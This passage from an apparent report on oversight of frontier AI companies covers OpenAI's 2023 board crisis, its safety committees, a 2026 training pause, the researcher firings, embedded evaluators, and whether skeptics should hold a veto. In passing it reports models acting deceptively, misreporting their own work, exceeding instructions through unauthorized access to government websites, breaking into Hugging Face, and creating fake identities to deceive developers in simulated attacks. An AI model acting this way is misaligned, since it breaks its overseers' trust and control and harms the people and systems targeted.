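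Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Three senior researchers quit that night, including Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. So there were people who worried about AI on both sides of the dispute.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

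On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

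### Whether the directors had good reason

In a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner gave examples of what the board had meant. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, he misled other directors to try to force her off the board. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with her account.

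Sutskever made similar complaints. In October 2025 he testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. But he acknowledged relying on secondhand accounts for some of his claims, and said the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

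These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a product is safe, even if no particular product worries them. Some of the silence may also have been a response to the board, since executives have reasons to tell a tough board less. Outsiders can't weigh the evidence because OpenAI has not released the full review.

The crisis is mainly evidence about what happens when a board uses its legal power against the wishes of nearly everyone it oversees. It is weak evidence about whether skeptics make good decisions about AI, because the directors were not vetoing a project.

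### Why a lawful decision lasted only days

The board could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for one they didn't want. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers to train and run its models. Microsoft had rights to the technology, so it could have continued much of the work if OpenAI's staff had moved there.

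An invented example shows why Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered. Suppose staying at OpenAI is worth 10 units to an employee if everyone else stays and 2 if everyone else leaves, and the value falls steadily in between. If the next best job is worth 4 units, the employee will leave only if they expect more than three-quarters of their colleagues to go. If Microsoft offers a job worth 8 units, that threshold drops to a quarter. Employees can use a public letter with hundreds of signatures to judge how many of their colleagues will leave.

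The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. The board would have had a better chance of making the dismissal last if it had gathered its evidence, prepared a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, though each step would have risked warning Altman.

Blocking a release should be easier than replacing a chief executive, because the company can keep running while a model is held back, and most of the staff will still have the leader they want. But if the leaders ignored a veto, the overseer's last resort inside the company would be to remove them, which OpenAI's board tried in 2023 without success.

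### The safety bodies that followed

Less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a 27-page policy for assessing the catastrophic risks of its models. Madry, who had come back with Altman, told Axios in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that "we really need to have science". An internal group would review the assessments and send its recommendations to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. The leaders would decide, but the board could override them, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*.

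That internal group is now called the Safety Advisory Group, and it still only advises. Under the current framework, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, so he helped oversee his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee that September, and OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* for The Verge. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

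The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which gave them leverage to set conditions. They confirmed the committee's power to halt a release and required its chair, Kolter, to stay off the new corporation's board, which gives him some distance from the business. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board instead, and can attend the corporation's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

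OpenAI's leaders can therefore hold back a model on their own, but they have no stated right to overrule the committee if it stops one. The Foundation's board appoints the committee and can change the committee's powers. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and most of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the corporation's board, so the committee was supposed to check most of the people who could weaken it.

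The agreements with the states do give the committee an ally that the 2023 board lacked. If OpenAI defied a refusal by the committee, an attorney general could take up the matter, and staff threats to resign would not change the company's legal obligations. Nobody has yet tested this in public.

### The pause before GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it had concluded that the model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This meant that Astra might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

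The Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's models had also just broken into Hugging Face, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

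OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The pause worked much like a delaying veto written into the company's own rules. OpenAI decided when the threshold applied and when it had done enough to continue.

A company can also change such a rule before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had similarly committed to pausing training if its models became too capable to control, but Axios reports that the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

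### Who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

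Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without permission. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which Ray (2026) quoted in the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

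OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Jain explained it, but it isn't known whether she made it, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether Kolter's committee asked for it. The company's leaders could have made the decision without any overseer using a veto.

The evidence is also only partly public. OpenAI described the kinds of failure it had found, but Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that this did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight of how companies make them. Both commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

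Comparing a model with its predecessor also sets a fairly low bar if the predecessor is unsafe. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

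Holding back GPT-6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) considers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson praises the decision but argues that no private company should make it, since OpenAI may not always be so careful and its competitors may take advantage of the delay.

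The loss was probably smaller than the loss from abandoning the technology, because OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions. In the earlier example with a 5 percent limit, a false block lost 10 units. If an improved version soon recovers most of that benefit, a false block loses only 2 units and the limit falls to about 1 percent. An enthusiastic company might therefore refuse a version that looked somewhat worse than the last one.

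OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Customers might also not want an agent that misreports its own work.

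The decision is good evidence that a leading AI company will sometimes restrain itself to its own disadvantage, and that its researchers' warnings can reach its leaders. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of giving skeptics a veto, because nothing suggests that the leaders wanted to release the model and had to give way. A better test would be a refusal by Kolter's committee that the leaders openly opposed. The committee's formal requests for delay may have been such cases, but Kolter's public testimony does not show how much resistance they met.

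### The dispute over the preparedness team

Overseers depend on the people who run the tests, and OpenAI reorganized that staff in the summer of 2026. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A single executive would run both, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

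The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

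OpenAI denied this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that this is roughly the arrangement the Financial Times had described. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

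The two sides may disagree mostly about whether people who work in separate groups under one head of safety still count as a team. Specialists placed among researchers may learn about problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. But Constantin argues that no single team now looks at all the risks together, and that a risk combining cyber and self-improvement capabilities could be missed because neither of two leaders takes responsibility for it.

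The merger with research raises a different problem, because an executive responsible for both the models and their safety is partly on the project team, by this report's definitions, and may judge the evidence with a launch date in mind. The safety staff evidently still had influence after the reorganization, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 two months later because of their tests. But the reorganization made Kolter's committee more important, as the main body whose members do not answer to the people building the models.

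### Three firings and a letter to the overseers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on the kind of evidence that overseers need, though none of them held a veto. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

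The researchers replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had followed the company's norms as they stood at the time. They described three quite different situations:

| Researcher | Work or access in question | The researchers' account |
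|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR about the Hugging Face incident | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Board members and senior executives knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email, originally for recruiting | She had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

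The researchers also denied leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumors that they had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them. Balesni wrote separately that he believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The researchers' account is far more detailed than OpenAI's, but they are defending themselves, and the company may be unable to rebut it without revealing confidential information. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher might follow colleagues' usual practice during an unprecedented investigation and still break a written rule. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether it treated these researchers more harshly than it would have treated others.

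The dispute can affect the remaining staff whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who isn't sure may decide not to tell an outside evaluator, or even Kolter's committee, about a worrying result. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture when he announced his departure in the same period, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

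The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help even if the firings were justified, because staff could speak freely within known limits. OpenAI has described the Safety and Security Committee's powers as covering safety measures and releases, so it is unclear whether the committee could have reviewed the firings.

Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with a reminder that OpenAI "is nothing without its people", a line employees posted in 2023 when they wanted Altman back. The staff won in 2023 because almost all of them threatened to leave together and had somewhere to go. By the fall of 2026, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so support for slowing down extended beyond a few safety researchers. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and three people whom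 the company has already fired can no longer withhold their labor.

### Employee-like access for outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, just after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI. Nine days later, GovAI, an AI governance research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper describes such access as covering a company's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

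After the firings, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI might use their case as a reason to end its work with METR or to restrict evaluators. OpenAI did not end that work, and on November 16 it announced agreements with four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
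| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

The evaluators will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see, but each has access only to what its agreed assessment requires. An employee who noticed something odd could ask a colleague in another team about it, whereas an evaluator with a fixed topic might have no right to investigate it further.

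Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. As of early December, OpenAI had given evaluators real but limited access, but not yet the ongoing, employee-like access that Altman promised.

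Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations might not achieve much if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release, so an evaluator with a serious finding would still have to persuade OpenAI's leaders or Kolter's committee to act.

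Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing rumors, but it makes evaluators depend on employees who know where the proof is and are willing to point it out. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired the researcher who had been METR's main technical contact.

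## Who is chosen, who accepts, and why they leave

A company could give its own safety staff the veto that outside evaluators lack. Akash (2024) suggested this in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, soon after OpenAI published its first policy on catastrophic risks. Akash wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the preparedness team each to be able to stop the development or release of a model. Either could do so if they thought the chance of a catastrophe was unacceptably high, even if the chief executive was confident about going ahead. OpenAI did not adopt the idea when it updated the policy in 2025.

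A reader replied that the proposal might well be good but overlooked an effect on hiring. Leaders who attach a veto to a post will probably take more care over who gets it. They may appoint a mild overseer who can block projects instead of a sharper critic who would have had to rely on persuasion, and the veto would do little good if the mild overseer never noticed a problem.

### When the selection objection holds

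The example with 100 projects can test this objection. At a true ratio of 19, the loss is 49 units when moderate leaders listen to a skeptic and 46 when the skeptic has a veto. It stays at 66 when a moderate has the veto, because the moderate blocks only projects the leaders would have blocked anyway.

Let *m* be the chance that attaching a veto to the post leads the leaders to appoint a moderate instead of a skeptic. The expected loss with a veto is then 46 + 20*m*. How large *m* can be before the veto does more harm than good depends on how the leaders treat advice:

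| Leaders' response to the skeptic's advice | Loss if the skeptic only advises | The veto is better if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Take it seriously | 49 | 15% |
| Ignore half of it | 57.5 | 57.5% |
| Ignore all of it | 66 | 100% |

The objection is strongest at a company whose leaders listen to criticism. If they ignore it, the adviser achieves nothing, so even a small chance of getting a skeptic with a veto is worth taking. But leaders who ignore advice are probably also the most determined to give the veto to someone mild, and if *m* is close to 100 percent, neither arrangement helps much.

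The objection also assumes that leaders would appoint a sharp critic if the post had no power. They might not, because an adviser can still embarrass a company, as Axon's board did by resigning. A capable critic might also turn down an advisory post as a waste of time but accept one with a veto, in which case the veto would improve the appointment.

When an outside body appoints the overseers, the people who fear the veto can't choose who holds it. In Zurich, animal-protection groups nominate their own members of the animal-experiment commission, so researchers can't pick the least critical candidates. The OpenAI Foundation is a less clear example because it is not entirely separate from the company it oversees. It put Christiano, a known skeptic, on a committee that can block releases, so seats with veto power don't always go to mild candidates, but that is only one seat.

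Outside appointers also have their own aims. Jaczko suited an administration that wanted to end the Yucca Mountain project, regardless of what Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do. Outside appointment protects against a company that wants a weak overseer, but the overseer appointed may ignore the mandate.

### Who wants the post

Leaders can choose only among people who want the job. Prendergast, who argued that hostile reviewers sometimes work harder, also studied who would apply. According to the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, when applicants' views vary widely and the employer cannot observe them, a post attracts both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, while people with views in between tend to stay away.

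A veto could make a review post more attractive to people with strong views without bringing in anyone else. Suppose the post pays 3 units less than applicants could earn elsewhere. Someone who cares a great deal about preventing harm values the post's influence at 5 units, as does someone who wants AI built as fast as possible and hopes to approve projects with little scrutiny. A person with mild views values the influence at 1 unit and doesn't apply. If a veto doubles these values, the first two people value the influence at 10 units and the mild person at 2, which is still less than the lost pay.

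The company could raise the pay by 3 units to attract people with milder views. But Prendergast warns that higher pay can also bring in applicants who care less about the work, which lowers average motivation.

A company looking for a reviewer who will search hard for faults wants enthusiasts least. If the reviewer will also hold a final veto, the company doesn't want people whose values put them against AI projects and who would veto every one.

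Many such opponents would probably decline the job. The skeptic in the 100-project example approves 64 projects, and someone who thinks nobody should build these systems may see each approval as helping to build them. Someone who planned to obstruct every project wouldn't have that problem, so if an outright opponent is eager for the job, the company has some reason to ask how they expect to do it.

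Prendergast's result depends on the employer not knowing what applicants think. This ignorance may be less of a problem with AI, because many people qualified to oversee it have published their views. But leaders who screen by reputation may mostly screen out skeptics, because a critic with a public record is easier to identify than a quiet enthusiast.

Employers can also sort applicants by ability. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020) ran a field experiment during Zambia's national recruitment drive for a new health care job. Offering career opportunities attracted applicants who were less motivated to help others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were just as motivated to help as the others. The health service hired them, and they performed better at every stage the researchers measured.

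If recruiting overseers works the same way as recruiting health workers, a company could offer pay, status and a veto without filling the post with careerists, as long as it can recognize talent. Talent is harder to recognize in overseers, because the results of good health care show up in patients fairly soon, while a company may not discover for years that an overseer approved something dangerous.

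### Resistance to a known skeptic

Even when an appointer wants a skeptic, the staff may resist. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said the appointment came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. One also said the agency had rushed the hiring.

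The employees reportedly worried that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism gives priority to the long-term future of humanity. Christiano was also known for estimating a 50 percent chance that AI development ends in "doom." According to an Ars Technica story reposted by Slashdot, some people feared that appointing an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific speculation.

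Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the announcement to April 16, and MeriTalk lists him as head of AI safety, one of five new members of the institute's leadership.

The evidence of a staff revolt is thin. Ars Technica called the VentureBeat report controversial and described the opposition as a rumor. VentureBeat reported only threats to resign, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether they came from a few people or much of the staff.

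The reported objection had some merit. NIST is known for careful measurement, and the new institute had to evaluate risks that nobody yet knew how to measure. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension, and that Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive away the agency's best people. He also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the president's executive order had assigned to the institute, which included evaluating AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

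Putting the risk of disaster at 50 percent doesn't make someone less objective than putting it near zero. Others can question either judgment, but only the person with the higher estimate is likely to be called a doomer. If the report was right, Christiano met this resistance even though the institute couldn't block a company's models. Opponents would have had more to object to if his post had come with a veto. The episode supports the idea that a reputation for concern about AI counts against a candidate, but it also shows that a determined outside appointer can choose that candidate anyway.

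### What wears overseers down

Most of the people interviewed in studies of ethics work at technology companies have to persuade others to act. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners described a lack of accountability, incentives that conflicted with their work, and managers who reacted mainly to outside pressure.

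Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to build ethics into products for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They identified three obstacles: companies gave ethics low priority because work was organized around product launches, they rewarded measurable results even though ethics is hard to measure, and they reorganized teams so often that ethics workers kept losing the contacts and knowledge they relied on. Ali and colleagues concluded that workers who raised ethical concerns took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

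These interviews help explain why the work is hard, but they can't show how many people burn out or whether ethics staff burn out more often than their colleagues. Neither study compared overseers who had a veto with those who didn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left that year, leaving about 16 of roughly 30. This is one person's estimate, with no comparison to turnover elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building human-level AI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

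The interviews and the recent departures suggest four causes of strain: responsibility without authority, repeated defeat, isolation and retaliation. A veto would affect each differently.

Of the strains that lead overseers to leave, a veto would most directly relieve that of having responsibility without authority. A person who has to write the safety report for a launch, but can't delay it, carries some of the blame for a decision that others make. A veto would give that person matching authority, but also more responsibility. Even a skeptic will approve some harmful projects, and a veto holder will have given them permission, while an adviser could at least point to an ignored warning.

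A veto should also mean that skeptical overseers lose less often, because they can stop a project without convincing anyone. It helps less if a higher body regularly overrides it, and being overridden might discourage an overseer more than having a memo ignored. Even a veto that holds may feel like a defeat if rivals build what the company blocked, as they often can in AI.

A skeptic's isolation could get worse with each sound project they block, because a team may have spent months on it. If one person holds the veto, all of those teams know whom to resent. A committee spreads the resentment among its members, who can support each other. Isolation also depends on whether others share the overseer's opinion, even if they lack the power to act on it. Many employees at AI companies have the same fears, so an overseer there may have more sympathizers than it seems.

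A veto would probably make retaliation worse. Leaders can ignore an unwelcome memo without consequences for themselves, but they can get past a final veto only by persuading or replacing the person who holds it. If OpenAI had fired a veto holder instead of three researchers who couldn't block anything, staff would have found it even harder to believe that the firing was unrelated to safety.

A veto seems likely to replace skeptics' frustration at being ignored with the pressure of being blamed. Some would find that a relief, but others leave before anyone offers them a veto.

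### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his resignation post, which Revkin reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon was 27 and said he was leaving the industry.

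SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that the researcher who resigned worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its basic knowledge. He was not an overseer, so his departure is weak evidence about the strain of reviewing other people's projects. It is better evidence about people who build AI while doubting that anyone should be building it so fast.

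Coxon's criticism was also narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. If he is right, hiring more safety researchers would not be enough unless they had some way to resist that pressure, which is roughly the case for a veto.

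He had less to gain and more to lose from speaking than most company insiders. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested, though he could be sincere and still wrong. It also shows how pay can keep doubters quiet, since another employee in his position could easily decide to wait two months.

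The resignation got far more attention than an internal objection would have. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern about AI risk in the following days, and says the companies' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. It is impossible to say how much Coxon influenced those calls, because the chief executives had been discussing the risks for years and OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face.

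David Robinson's work on OpenAI's safety reports was closer to oversight. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. OpenAI learns by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Robinson wrote that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

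His argument fits the approval rule. Trial and error works well when failures do little harm and can be fixed quickly. As failures become more harmful, the highest acceptable risk falls, and a company that keeps releasing models by the old standard will approve many it should have stopped. According to The News International, Robinson wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, and thought OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. The workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had described the same pressure to launch quickly.

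Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated the criticism to NPR's Scott Simon (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This challenges the idea that a veto would solve the problem, since a veto is itself a rule. In a company that treats each refusal as an obstacle to the next launch, staff may withhold evidence from the overseer or try to get around the decision. But a rule can change a culture if people see it used. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier gives that reply some support.

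### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced models. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work inside these companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model.

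Bengio's other argument was about self-deception. He wrote that he had spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. He also quoted Coxon, who described the people who stay as having "accepted that the whole race is happening" and trying to do their own part as safely as they can.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepted that Anthropic's staff and leaders are sincere, but argued that if they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh saw this in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more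 capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

Overseers can be captured this way without favors or future jobs. Skepticism may not protect them much, because the argument appeals most to people who worry about what a careless rival would do. After leaving, Zarkesh changed views further during hundreds of conversations with outsiders, but some of them worked in AI safety and the media and may have had a shared outlook of their own.

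Bengio has an interest in the outcome too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join that kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His interest doesn't undermine his argument, but it means he was offering an alternative as well as criticizing the companies.

### The case for staying

Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public does, which is the best argument against his own advice. OpenAI's researchers could raise concerns about GPT-6.1 because they were there to test it. Some kinds of influence are also hard to have from outside the companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes how Carlsmith, after years of work on AI risk, left a job at a foundation to help design the character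 of Anthropic's Claude models.

Another argument is that someone worse would take the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that former colleagues can either stop and watch less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm (Benton, 2026). Many of these colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Benton's former manager, Evan Hubinger, still works at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent.

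The strength of this argument depends on how good the replacement would be. Suppose a researcher finds 4 serious faults a year and the replacement would find 3. Staying catches only 1 extra fault, so the researcher should leave if they could find 2 elsewhere that nobody else would have found. But if many experienced people leave at once, the next replacement might find only 1, and staying would catch 3 extra faults. Bengio's advice is therefore safer for one person to follow than for hundreds. A mass departure would also put much more pressure on a company, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, but only if the company couldn't do without the people leaving.

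Departures also change the group that remains. Imagine ten safety researchers who put the risk of disaster at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 percent, for an average of 27.5. Suppose each of them leaves if their own estimate is more than 15 points above the group's average, because they feel too isolated. The two most worried leave first, and the average falls to 22.5. The researcher at 40 percent is now more than 15 points above the average and leaves as well. The group settles at an average of 20, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company later gives a veto to someone on its staff, it will have to choose from a less worried group.

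Benton planned to join METR, an outside evaluator, which avoids part of the dilemma. Benton argued that the public will not support limits on AI while it can't see what the companies are doing. An evaluator can't fix a problem directly but can report it to people other than the company's leaders. METR is small, so one experienced researcher may make more difference there than at Anthropic. But if all such researchers moved to outside groups, those groups would have fewer people inside the companies to ask.

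These arguments apply more to some skeptics than to others. In the example with a ratio of 19, if leaders ignore an adviser completely, the loss is 66 units whether the adviser stays or goes, and a public resignation might attract attention. If a skeptic with a veto resigns and the leaders appoint a moderate instead, the loss rises from 46 to 66. Someone who can block a release therefore has a stronger reason to stay than someone who can only write about it, provided they would still use the veto. The loss would also be 66 if the skeptic had slowly become a moderate, and Zarkesh's experience suggests that such a person might not notice the change until after leaving.

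## Ways to limit and protect a skeptic's veto

A skeptic who stays in the post can still misuse the veto, or lose it after using it well. Organizations can write rules against both dangers, but the rules conflict, because anything that helps a team override an unreasonable veto also helps it override a justified one.

### Rules against deadlock

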